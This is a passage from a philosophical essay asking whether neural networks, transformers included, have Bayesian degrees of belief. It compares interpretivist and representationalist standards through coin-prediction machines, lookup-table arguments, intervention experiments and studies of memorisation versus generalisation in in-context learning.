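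Editing an internal state can produce one that the network doesn't reach in normal operation. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unusual state can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and if that pathway happens to produce the predicted output, the experiment appears to confirm a false hypothesis. An edit may also have side effects that the experimenter doesn't measure.

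This worry applies to Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment. After one effect, the belief coordinate is normally +1 or −1. Adding one unit gives 2 or 0, neither of which occurs at that stage, and only an edit that reverses the sign gives a value that normally occurs there. The orderly results for other shifts show that the later layers respond smoothly, but the sign reversal is the best evidence of what they do in ordinary use.

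### Mappings that fit any algorithm

An experimenter can also make the test too easy by choosing a convenient translation. For example, a lookup table with no counters can pass if we label each stored sequence by its counts and by its place in the alphabetical list of sequences with those counts. Heads-tails-heads is second among the three sequences with two heads and one tail. If we change the counts to one head and two tails and keep "second", the labels now refer to tails-heads-tails, and the table outputs 2/5. The prediction changes as it should, but only because changing the "counts" under this translation replaces the whole sequence.

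Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any one-to-one mapping, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, given a few assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different states, that each layer can give rise to every output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm.

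Their experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, a model had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With a flexible enough mapping, they got perfect results from language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The mapping had learned which edits would produce the right answers. Linear mappings gave near-perfect results only after the model had been trained.

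Allowing only linear edits also exposes the lookup table. Suppose it stores heads-tails-heads as 1, 0, 1 in three units. The simplest linear edit that lowers the number of heads from two to one subtracts a third from each unit, leaving 2/3, −1/3, 2/3, which matches no row of the table. Mohammadpour and Franke's evidence is fairly safe from this objection, because moving a state along one straight line leaves little room for the mapping itself to produce the effect. But a network could store a posterior in a curved form that linear edits would miss, so the restriction can also reject a genuine case.

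Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived mapping shows, in a minimal sense, that a network implements an algorithm, because the edits do control the output. But they say such a mapping explains little unless it also helps predict how the network will handle inputs that were not used to find it. On this view, the held-out context in Mohammadpour and Franke's study is as important as the edits.

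Success in such small networks is still weak evidence about large ones. Mohammadpour and Franke used a task with a known posterior, and could trace the posterior to one direction and one normalisation step. They acknowledge that their results do not transfer directly to large models. In the flight study, the belief was spread over many positions and layers, and the researchers could alter it only crudely.

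### What an interpretivist can accept

An interpretivist can accept these results as discoveries about how networks produce behaviour and treat the altered networks as further cases to interpret. Mohammadpour and Franke's double measurement is also useful to an interpretivist, because if the edit had changed the prediction of the cause but not of the unseen effect, no single belief about the cause would have fitted both outputs.

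An interpretivist can still talk about internal representations. Geiger and colleagues quote Dennett's 1978 remark that the content of an internal state depends on "its function in the system". Interpretivists and representationalists disagree about failed edits, which could give a representationalist, but not a pure interpretivist, a reason to deny that a well-behaved network has the belief.

A supplemented interpretationist, who compares the attribution with a mechanical explanation, might even count Mohammadpour and Franke's results against belief. Their networks respond too weakly to a second effect in the held-out context. Averaging and normalisation explain the weak response, whereas someone who attributed the correct Bayesian posterior to the networks would have predicted the full response.

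## How each standard classifies different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Machines that work in different ways can make identical predictions about a coin. Each of the five machines below first outputs 1/2, then 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5 as the coin lands heads, tails, heads. All five also agree after every other sequence of tosses in a twenty-toss game. A pure interpretivist has to treat them alike, while other versions of the two standards can distinguish between them.

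### Five ways to predict the same coin

The most literal Bayesian machine stores a probability for each of eleven possible biases. It can't store one for every number between 0 and 1, but the eleven-point prior gives the same predictions as the uniform prior throughout the game. The machine updates all eleven probabilities by Bayes' rule after each toss. After heads, tails, heads, its largest probability is 0.23, for a bias of about 0.63. It then multiplies each bias by its probability and adds the products, which gives 3/5.

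The counting machine stores only the numbers 2 and 1. It adds one to each, then divides the new heads count by the sum of the two new counts. Before the last toss, the stored counts can add up to any whole number from 0 to 19, so 210 states are enough.

A recurrent machine might store the same two counts and a third number that depends on the order of the tosses. For example, it could halve this number at each toss and add 1 if the coin lands heads. After heads, tails, heads, it holds 2, 1 and 1.25, and after tails, heads, heads, it holds 2, 1 and 1.5. It doesn't use the third number to predict, so it outputs 3/5 in both cases. The three numbers together identify the whole sequence, so the machine has 1,048,575 possible states before the last toss, one for each history. The surplus memory that researchers have measured in trained recurrent networks may be of this kind.

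A transformer can keep the tosses themselves and work out each prediction afresh. Its attention mechanism takes a weighted average of values from different positions in the sequence. Suppose that a marker with the value 1/2 opens every sequence, that heads has the value 1 and tails 0, and that the marker gets twice the weight of a toss. After heads, tails, heads, the average is

2/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 1 = 3/5

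For h heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (h+1)/(n+2), which is the Bayesian formula. When the fourth toss arrives, the weights become 1/3 for the marker and 1/6 for each toss, and the transformer recomputes the whole average. This is a hand-built example, and a trained transformer may work differently.

The lookup table also keeps the sequence, but it does no arithmetic. For heads-tails-heads, it returns the stored value, 3/5. It has 1,048,575 entries, one for each possible history before the last toss, and takes up about 1.3 megabytes at ten bits per entry.

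Most of these entries are redundant. A programmer could arrange the table as a tree in which each node contains a prediction and the addresses of two other nodes, one for heads and one for tails. The subtrees that start at heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are then identical, so the programmer can merge them. Merging all identical subtrees leaves 210 nodes, one for each pair of counts, which take up about 5,500 bits. The merged table still only looks up its answers, but its states correspond one to one with those of the counting machine.

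### What trained transformers compute

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested transformers on what they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks where the exact posterior is known and memorising every case is impossible.

In one task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. After five pairs, for example, each of the 15 remaining outputs has a probability of 1/15. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, and a table with a row for every possible sequence of pairs would need more than 10³⁶ rows. The network has 2.67 million parameters, so it cannot contain such a table.

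A second task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence comes from a new model. The network receives that model's probabilities at the start, then makes a prediction after each of 20 observations. The other two tasks are linear regression with three unknown coefficients and a recall task in which the network receives a list of cues and targets and must supply the target for a given cue.

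Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy of the network's predictions with the entropy of the exact Bayesian ones. The average difference was 0.003 bits on the pairing task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models, where it rose to only 0.029 bits for sequences of 50 observations. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so they also compared the distributions directly. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence was below 0.001 nats on those two tasks and 0.034 nats on regression (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

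They then compared four architectures. Mamba and the LSTM both carry a memory forward from step to step, but Mamba can adjust what it keeps more flexibly. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) receives the whole history at once and has no attention or memory.

| Architecture | Pairing task, entropy error in bits | Hidden Markov models, entropy error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
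| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing Bayesian inference into three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, moving a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving a stored item by its content. On their account, the transformer has all three, Mamba has the first two, the LSTM has only the first and the MLP has none. The MLP's failure shows that access to the whole history and the right loss are not enough to produce Bayesian predictions.

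The hidden Markov results are weaker evidence about what each architecture can do. The transformer in this comparison had about 650 times the error of the specially tuned transformer, which was nearly the same size, and this gap is much larger than any between architectures in the same column. The LSTM may also have failed for a narrower reason than an inability to move beliefs forward. The recurrent networks that Lambrechts and colleagues and Hennig and colleagues studied tracked changing hidden states, but the rules of their tasks stayed the same across episodes. Here the LSTM had to read and apply new rules for every sequence. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion to what each architecture achieved under their training method.

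#### Evidence from inside the transformer

On the pairing task, the first layer gives different inputs nearly independent directions, and deeper layers increasingly focus attention on the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Removing any one layer made the error more than ten times larger, and removing one attention head in the first layer was especially damaging. The trained network's attention outputs lie along a smooth curve, ordered by the posterior's entropy.

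The curve is weak evidence that these outputs carry the posterior. For a new input, the entropy depends only on how many pairs came before it. After ten pairs there are 184,756 possible sets of remaining outputs, all with the same entropy but different posteriors. A state that recorded only the position in the sequence would also lie along a curve ordered by entropy. The deletions show that the network depends on the deleted parts. Showing that it uses a state as a posterior would require replacing one posterior with another, as Ehrlich and colleagues did.

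Agarwal and colleagues say their central claim is about the function from inputs to outputs that the transformer computes, and an interpretivist needs nothing more to attribute beliefs. The network is far too small to contain a lookup table, so the results also help to exclude that mechanism, but they leave open whether the network has a state that meets the representationalist standard.

### Whether a rebuilt posterior is a belief

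The representational standard requires a state to change according to Bayes' rule. This could mean only that the states at successive steps must agree with the rule, or it could mean that each state must also result from the previous state and the new observation. The counting machine meets both requirements, but a transformer that recomputes its state from the full history at each toss can meet only the weaker one.

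A doctor with a poor memory might reread a patient's whole file before every appointment and form an opinion from it. We would say that the doctor had an opinion at each appointment, and that it was reasonable if it fitted the file. This supports the weaker requirement. Bayes' rule also supports it, because it gives the same posterior whether one takes in the evidence all at once or one item at a time.

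However, beliefs usually also affect how people respond to later evidence. If a fault added an extra head to the counting machine's memory, the error would carry over into all its later predictions. If an experimenter changed the hand-built transformer's average from 3/5 to 4/5, only that one prediction would be wrong, because the transformer would compute the next one from the unaltered tosses. This transformer retains only a record of the evidence. It seems reasonable to say that a rebuilt posterior can be a degree of belief while the network uses it, but that the network does not hold that belief between tosses.

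Even this requires the network to build a posterior. The hand-built transformer arguably does not, since its calculation produces only 3/5, which does not show how much evidence there was. Suppose it also had to give the probability that the next two tosses would both land heads. This is 0.40 after two heads and a tail, but about 0.37 after 11 heads and 7 tails, although the next-toss prediction is 3/5 in both cases. The transformer would then need something more, such as the weight on the marker, which shrinks as tosses accumulate and, together with the average, determines both counts.

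Real transformers can fall between the two kinds of updating. Each layer can use what the layer below computed at earlier positions, so a belief formed at one toss can contribute to the belief at the next, but each such step requires another layer. The tuned transformer for hidden Markov models has nine layers, so it cannot update one belief 20 times in sequence and must process several observations together. Agarwal and colleagues infer a "recursive" algorithm from the slow growth of its errors on longer sequences, but the algorithm can't be the usual one, which updates a single belief after each observation.

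### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses a lookup table for conversation to argue that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. He imagines programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeping those in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything anyone could type within the hour.

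Block's argument covers what the machine would do as well as what it actually does, so an interpretivist can't answer that a cleverer judge would have exposed the machine. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. He allows that Martians who thought very differently from us could still be intelligent, so long as their behaviour did not come from something like the machine's table.

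Block says the machine is unintelligent because the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves to the other. In a note, however, he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, because the real fault is that its processing is so elementary.

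Neither explanation clearly separates the coin table from the counting machine. If training had filled in the table's entries, no programmer would have thought of them. The table's processing is elementary, but so is the counting machine's, which only adds one to a count and divides. Both machines would probably fail Block's standard for intelligence. An argument that only one of them has a degree of belief about the coin needs a more specific difference between them.

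In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree with Block about the conversation machine and extend the case to a whole life. They imagine a creature with a table of every response a person would make to every possible sequence of sensations. Every entry exists from the start, and what happens to the creature affects only which entry is active, whereas a thinker's earlier thoughts help determine the content of later ones. They compare the creature to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore does not fully understand what a square root is.

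The counting machine meets this requirement in a small way, since after heads, tails, heads it holds a 2 because it added 1 to an earlier 1. The merged table's 210 states match the counting machine's exactly, but the table fails the requirement because all its entries were there before the first toss. A transformer that rebuilds its posterior also fails if the requirement is that later beliefs come from earlier ones, but unlike the table, it computes something new from its evidence at each step.

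### Interpretivist replies

#### The table could not exist

The easiest reply is that the conversation table is physically impossible. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Read the Sequences' *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes Dennett calling the table a "fantasy". Block answers that a single possible counterexample, even one nobody could build, refutes the claim that intelligence is simply a capacity for sensible behaviour.

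Whether this answer works against interpretivism depends on how strong a claim the interpretivist makes. Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes the view as the claim that we can know, without any observation, that someone's beliefs are exactly those an ideal interpreter would attribute. An impossible machine can be a counterexample to that claim, but not to the more modest claim that, in the actual world, systems that behave like believers are believers. According to *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013), Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing similarly, by arguing that his claim was only about the actual world.

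An interpretivist cannot dismiss the coin table as too large to build, because it takes up only 1.3 megabytes and fits easily on a phone. That objection applies only to longer games. For 100 tosses, the full table would need about 10³⁰ entries, while a counting machine would need 5,050 states. Good behaviour at that length is strong evidence that a machine does not contain a full table, but an interpretivist still has to say whether such a table would have beliefs if it existed.

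#### The table has the beliefs

An interpretivist can also accept that the table has beliefs. McDermott supports this by considering how the table might be made. Programmers often replace a calculation with stored answers to save time. Read the Sequences gives the example of a program that multiplies two numbers between 1 and 100, which can either calculate the product each time or look it up among 10,000 stored results. If someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into Block's table. McDermott argues that anyone who attributed mental states to the original program should attribute them to the converted one, since the conversion only made it faster.

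In the coin task, the procedure would run the counting machine on all 1,048,575 histories and record its outputs, so every entry in the table would come from the counts. But the calculation is finished before anyone tosses the coin, and the new evidence only selects a stored result. If belief is partly a way of responding to evidence, converting the machine into a table may have removed something belief requires. Similarly, an answer key does not understand mathematics just because a mathematician prepared it. McDermott would object that this comparison focuses on the simple program that looks up entries, when a person should be compared with the whole table.

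In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) says that a mechanism "wired up rationally" needs to do no further thinking because it will do the rational thing anyway, which favours McDermott's side. He assigns content to parts of a system according to how well they perform their functions, and the coin table performs its function perfectly. But he also holds that one cannot install a single belief in someone who lacks all the related ones. By that reasoning, no single row of the table is a belief, and the best candidate is the pattern across all the rows.

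*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* offers another defence of behaviourism. It accepts that Block's machine is unintelligent, but argues that this is because of a fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. This defence cannot be used for the coin table, because its outputs within the twenty tosses are the same as the counting machine's.

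#### A further condition excludes the table

The remaining reply is to add a condition about how the system works. Block reports that Dennett answered an early version of his argument by counting sensible behaviour as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. This condition excludes the coin table, which roughly doubles in size with each extra toss, and accepts the counters, since the counting machine only occasionally needs another bit of memory.

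Block replies that anyone who adds this condition concedes psychologism, because behaviour is no longer enough. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, some version of the table might pass, as the coin table does for twenty tosses. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, since human thinking may rely on methods that become unmanageable on longer tasks.

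Byrne describes a more open-ended version, in which the ideal interpreter may learn any internal facts that would count against attributing beliefs. His example comes from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who imagined a brainless human body controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do, given each possible combination of past and present stimulation. Peacocke denied that this "Martian marionette" has beliefs. Byrne finds that debatable, but points out that an interpretivist who agrees with Peacocke can tell the interpreter about the computer.

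Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to Dennett the condition that attributing beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as an artefact. This condition favours the coin table over the counting machine, whereas Dennett's condition on search favours the counting machine. An engineer who didn't know where the table's entries came from would have to list them all, so the interpreter's description is far shorter and the table passes. The counting machine fails because an engineer can describe it as briefly as the interpreter can. The table would lose its advantage if the engineer learned that all its entries followed one formula.

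### The verdicts compared

The table below applies each view to the claim that the machine has the Bayesian degree of belief about the coin after heads, tails, heads. Supplemented interpretivism has two entries because the result depends on which condition is added. The "gain" condition requires that attributing beliefs explain the machine better than a mechanical account does, and the "growth" condition requires that the machine avoid exponential growth.

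| Mechanism | Pure interpretivism | Supplemented interpretivism | Consistent interpretation of states | Liberal representationalism | Strict representationalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven probabilities | Yes | Gain: no. Growth: yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about eleven biases |
| Two counts | Yes | Gain: no. Growth: yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts and order | Yes | Gain: no. Growth: yes | Yes, with any prior | Yes | No |
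| Trained transformer that recomputes | Yes | Gain: yes. Growth: yes | Yes, with any prior, if the history is the state | If it builds and uses a sufficient statistic | If it builds and uses explicit probabilities |
| Full lookup table | Yes | Gain: yes. Growth: no | Yes, with any prior | No | No |
| Merged table of 210 nodes | Yes | Gain: yes. Growth: yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when all the views allow that a machine has a belief, they may differ on what the belief is. The machine with eleven probabilities assigns no probability to a bias of exactly 0.6. A strict representationalist would say it is certain the coin has one of eleven biases. An interpretivist who sees only twenty tosses could attribute a uniform prior to it.

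If a machine has a different state for every history, an observer can consistently interpret it as having any prior. The full table, the machine that remembers order and the transformer's stored sequence all meet this condition. Taking the outputs into account rules out priors that give the wrong predictions, but it doesn't distinguish the machines. For the transformer, the observer has to treat the whole history as the state, because the activations at one position alone don't determine those at the next.

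A liberal representationalist accepts any sufficient statistic that the machine uses in the right way. The full table's stored sequence is a sufficient statistic, and changing it to tails-heads-tails would lower the output to 2/5. If that were enough, the table would qualify, so the liberal needs a further reason to answer "no". The reason is that the table has a separate entry for each history. If its entry for heads-tails-heads were wrong, its predictions after tails-heads-heads would still be correct. The counting machine uses one state for all three orders of two heads and one tail, so a fault in how it handles those counts would affect all three in the same way. A liberal can call that shared state the machine's belief.

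The machine that stores counts and order passes for the same reason, as long as its output depends only on the counts, and the merged table does too. If an experimenter moved the table from the node for two heads and one tail to the node for one head and two tails, its output would fall to 2/5, and another head would raise it to 1/2, exactly as in the counting machine. A liberal who holds that the format of a state doesn't matter has no good reason to accept the machines that store counts and reject this table. The table would fail Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's requirement, but that requirement concerns where states come from, and a liberal need not accept it.

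The strict view requires the machine to encode its uncertainty explicitly, which neither the counts nor the merged table does. A trained transformer might meet this standard. Shai and colleagues used a linear probe to read the probabilities of hidden states from their transformers, which is close to an explicit encoding, but they did not test whether the networks used it. Either kind of representationalist could also reject the transformer by requiring a belief to persist from one toss to the next.

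Several of these disagreements are between members of the same camp. The strict and liberal representationalists differ over the counts, the counts with order and the merged table, while the liberal representationalist and the pure interpretivist clearly differ only over the full table. The two conditions for supplemented interpretivism give opposite answers in four of the six rows. Knowing only that someone is an interpretivist or a representationalist is therefore little help in predicting how they would classify a network that counts. We would also need to know which facts about the mechanism the interpretivist thinks matter, and whether the representationalist thinks a sufficient statistic is enough.

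## Whether differences in mechanism show up under changed conditions

The five coin predictors agree after every sequence in a twenty-toss game, but a longer game can distinguish them. After twenty tosses with twelve heads, the counting machine outputs 13/22 for the next toss, while the full lookup table has no entry for a sequence of that length. The machine that stores eleven probabilities still makes predictions, but they can only converge to one of its eleven biases. If the coin's true bias is 0.6, then after about a thousand tosses this machine will put the probability of heads at about 0.635, while the counting machine will put it close to 0.6.

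If two machines respond identically to every possible input, the dispute over which of them has beliefs makes no difference to how we should predict their behaviour. But two machines that respond identically only on a limited range of inputs, such as those in a network's training, can do so by different mechanisms, which may lead them to respond differently to other inputs.

### Changing one part of a problem at a time

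Psychologists face a similar problem with human perception. In many experiments, people judge positions and time their movements nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian would. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak test of whether perception is Bayesian inference. They describe a process that combines visual cues almost optimally but hardly resembles the Bayesian calculation.

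They propose a stronger test, the *transfer test*, which changes one of the separable parts of a Bayesian decision and leaves the others alone. These parts are the prior, the likelihood (the probability of each observation in each state of the world), and the gain function (the reward for each action in each state). An agent that stores the parts separately can combine the new one with the old ones at once, whereas an agent that has only learned which response brings the most reward after each observation has to start learning again.

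Suppose a new rule doubles the coin predictor's loss whenever the coin lands heads, which raises the best output after heads, tails, heads from 3/5 to 3/4. One change to the counting machine's output rule corrects all its outputs, while the full table needs 1,048,575 new entries. If the prior changes to Beta(10,10), the counting machine needs only new constants in its formula. But a network with fixed weights can adjust only if its input reveals the new conditions. Otherwise, the test measures how much retraining the network needs.

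*Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) reviews an experiment in which Hudson and colleagues trained people to touch a target after specified lengths of time. They then introduced four reward schedules, in which arriving during one interval earned 5 points and arriving during another lost 15. People came close to the best possible timing under all four schedules, with no obvious sign of gradual learning. A simulated learner that shifted its timing after each penalty or miss reached roughly the same averages, but its successive reaches were correlated, unlike people's. The two could therefore be told apart by the order of their responses but not by the averages.

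Transfer was only partial in other experiments. In *Are we really Bayesian?* (Lin, Do and colleagues, 2024), people guessed where a coin had landed in a pond, using five dots that represented splashes. They first learned how accurate the thrower was, and then met a new combination of thrower and splash pattern. Each person's transfer score was the change in the weight they gave to the dots, divided by the change an ideal Bayesian with the same estimates of prior and likelihood would have made, so 1 means perfect transfer and 0 means none. The average was 0.59 for people who had learned about two throwers one after the other and 0.46 for those who had learned about both together, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, people did better with a new amount of scatter if it lay between two familiar amounts than if it lay outside them, but they fell short of the ideal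 in both cases.

Kiryakova and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, ran a similar experiment with a hidden octopus and introduced the widest scatter of dots only in the last two of five blocks. A Bayesian would rely less on these dots, but people did not rely on them significantly less until the researchers told them that the two priors differed in how variable they were. If belief required full transfer, the people in these studies would have had no beliefs about where the coin or the octopus was. Partial transfer is therefore a more reasonable standard for networks too.

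### Realism and instrumentalism about Bayesian models

Maloney and Zhang describe two extremes in how researchers use Bayesian models of perception. At one, the model is only a benchmark for the best possible performance, and at the other, perception is taken to be Bayesian inference. In 2012, the philosopher Matteo Colombo and the neuroscientist Peggy Seriès defended an instrumentalist view, arguing that these models are useful for predicting and organising behavioural data but that their success does not show that the brain performs Bayesian inference. The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends realism, the view that the perceptual system has states that roughly correspond to the model's priors and posteriors.

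Transfer between tasks matters to this dispute because it suggests that the tasks share a stored assumption. People usually assume that light comes from above when they judge whether a shaded shape bulges outwards or inwards. Adams, Graf and Ernst gave people feedback through touch that implied a different direction of light. Their judgements of shape shifted accordingly, and the shift carried over to a different visual task. A realist can explain this by saying that the feedback changed a single stored prior that both tasks use. An instrumentalist can fit the same new prior to both sets of results, but has less to say about why they changed together.

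Realism about Bayesian models is close to the representational standard, but instrumentalism about them differs from interpretivism. An instrumentalist does not infer from a model's success that anything in the brain corresponds to the model's posterior. For an interpretivist like Dennett, having a belief consists in that kind of success, whatever the brain contains. An instrumentalist and an interpretivist can therefore accept the same behavioural evidence and disagree about whether it establishes belief.

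### Agents tested on altered versions of their tasks

Kuo and colleagues tested whether their agents' skills carried over to altered tasks. They trained both kinds of agent on the problem in which the tiger moves and the sounds are 70 per cent reliable, then tested them with sounds that were 80 per cent reliable, without further training. The agent that had learned to predict as well as act scored −15.9 on average, close to the best possible return. The conventional agent scored −25.6. (The standard errors were 3.8 and 1.8.)

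An agent can do well here without noticing that the sounds have become more reliable. In the simpler problem where the tiger stays put, an ideal Bayesian who thought the sounds were 70 per cent reliable would need one side to lead by three sounds before opening the other door had a positive expected value. With sounds that are 80 per cent reliable, a lead of two is enough. An agent that kept the old figure would lose a few extra points by listening longer but would rarely open the tiger's door. The high score therefore does not show that the agent learned the new likelihood, since sensible use of the old one could also produce it.

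Kuo and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the oracle bandit in which the best arm was always one of the first five, then moved the best arm to one of the other five and let training continue. The predictive agent learned the new version significantly faster.

The predictive agent's bottleneck also matched the Bayesian belief state more closely, which may explain why it generalised better. But this is a correlation across two training methods, and the methods could have affected generalisation in other ways. The conventional agent also did worse with the 70 per cent sounds it had trained on, so its policy may simply have been poorer before the test.

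Experimenters could get stronger evidence by changing only the representation. For example, they could replace the predictive agent's bottleneck state with a less accurate version and see whether the agent lost its advantage. They could also train many agents by the same method and check whether those with closer matches generalised better.

### Networks that act on a broader prior than their training tasks

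Suppose a training program picks eight biases at random and generates every training sequence from coins with those biases. The lowest possible training loss requires a prior that covers only those eight. A network might instead behave as if it had a uniform prior, which would slightly raise its loss on the training coins but lower its loss on any other coin.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this choice with linear regression. Each task was a list of eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. A transformer received up to 16 noisy examples of a task and predicted the output for each new input. The researchers fixed the number of training tasks and compared the network with two Bayesian predictors. The *memorising predictor* has a prior that covers only the training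 tasks, and it averages their coefficients, weighted by how well each task fits the examples. The *generalising predictor* uses the full normal distribution as its prior, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalising predictor, ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task made the network more like the memorising predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it, although memorising would still have given a lower training loss there.

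Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised the tasks imprecisely. They gave the memorising predictor a blurred prior, which spread probability around each training task, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better on new tasks than this predictor.

"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means that the network does not use the training tasks as its prior, though it is close to an ideal Bayesian with a broader prior. This is a problem for anyone who works out a network's beliefs from its history alone. An interpreter who followed Dennett's procedure would attribute the prior that best served the network's training goal, and would then wrongly predict poor performance on new tasks. Representationalists who use the training distribution to decide what a state represents would have the same problem.

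The network's size also affects which prior it acts on. For a smaller transformer, the threshold fell between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. If both networks learned from the same 8,192 tasks, more training would therefore move the smaller one towards the broad prior and the larger one towards the memorised list.

#### Generalisation that fades with training

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed such networks through training. Transformers trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up close to the memorising predictor, while those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, so their errors on new tasks fell and then rose again, a pattern called *transient generalisation*.

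Carroll and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, the preferred solution after n training samples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + c × ln n

where c measures the solution's complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple but less accurate solution can win early and lose later. Suppose memorising reduces the loss by 0.01 but increases c by 10. The general solution is then preferable until about 9,100 samples. If memorising reduces the loss by only 0.001, the switch comes at about 117,000. Adding tasks narrows the gap in loss, and Carroll and colleagues expected it to make memorising more complex as well, so the switch should come later. Their estimates of complexity did rise with the number of tasks, but levelled off above 32.

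The explanation is incomplete because gradient-based training is not Bayesian inference over weights. The theory also implies that networks trained on any finite number of tasks should eventually memorise them, yet the networks above the threshold never switched from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity and insufficient training as possible reasons but reach no firm conclusion.

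Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into a formula for a network's outputs. They treat each output as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors' outputs, with weights that depend on each predictor's loss and complexity and on the amount of training. With three free parameters, the formula almost perfectly predicted transformers' outputs throughout training, without using the transformers' internal weights. It worked for regression, a classification task, and drawing balls from urns, which is the coin task with more than two outcomes.

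While a network is between the two predictors, it may have no single posterior. For example, suppose a coin predictor always gives equal weight to the prediction from a uniform prior and the prediction that the coin is fair. It assigns heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.109 and heads-tails-heads a probability of 0.104, though both contain two heads and one tail, so its predictions are not exchangeable. A Bayesian who was unsure which prediction to trust would instead change the weights as the tosses came in. An interpretivist can describe such a network as roughly Bayesian or say that it is indeterminate which prior it has. A representationalist could look inside it for two mechanisms, each with its own posterior.

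In 2026, Aswadi and colleagues found the same two phenomena in posteriors recovered by predictive Monte Carlo, which uses only a network's own continuations. The recovered posterior first came close to the generalising one and later moved to the memorising one, with 32 training tasks for regression and urns and eight for Markov chains. For urns, the posteriors showed the shift that comes with more training tasks, which a comparison of predictions after the same short prompts had not shown.

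### Predicting a network's mistakes

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, used a Bayesian model to predict how transformers would respond to conditions outside their training. Their reference predictor, *informed Bayes*, starts with the correct family of sources and the correct prior. They first confirmed that transformers learn the prior. They trained one network on coins whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. On coins from the first group, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the corresponding Bayesian predictors.

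In a harder test, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers changed independently of each other. After training, the researchers shuffled the 64 labels. Informed Bayes still assumes two independent sequences, which is now false, so it can never fully learn the pattern. In one setting, its loss should in theory remain about 2.24 bits per symbol above that of a predictor with full knowledge of the source. After 1,024 symbols, the excess was 2.30 bits for informed Bayes and 2.31 for the transformer. A learner that treated the 64 symbols as unrelated would eventually have learned the shuffled sequence, so the transformer seems to have kept the same false assumption as informed Bayes.

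The second test replaced the rules for one or both numbers partway through a sequence. Informed Bayes should lose twice as much from two changes as from one, or 0.345 extra bits per symbol at the end of the sequence. The transformer lost 0.350. This is weaker evidence for Bayesian updating, because any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way will show the same doubling.

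The other two tests examined when a network uses particular kinds of evidence. When a symbol appeared for the first time, transformers used what had followed other symbols only if they had trained on sources where that was informative. Those transformers' predictions were within 0.015 bits of informed Bayes. When a symbol reappeared, a predictor could raise the probability of whatever had followed it before. In one setting, using the order of the symbols in this way improved a transformer's predictions by 0.263 bits and those of informed Bayes by 0.262. Neither benefited where order carried no information.

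Because these predictions include specific errors, they support attributing a prior to the network better than high scores alone would. But Feder and Urbanke say that matching losses do not establish that a network computes a posterior. They intervened on the data but not on the networks' internal states, and the networks were small and trained on artificial sequences.

### When revising the attribution stops being informative

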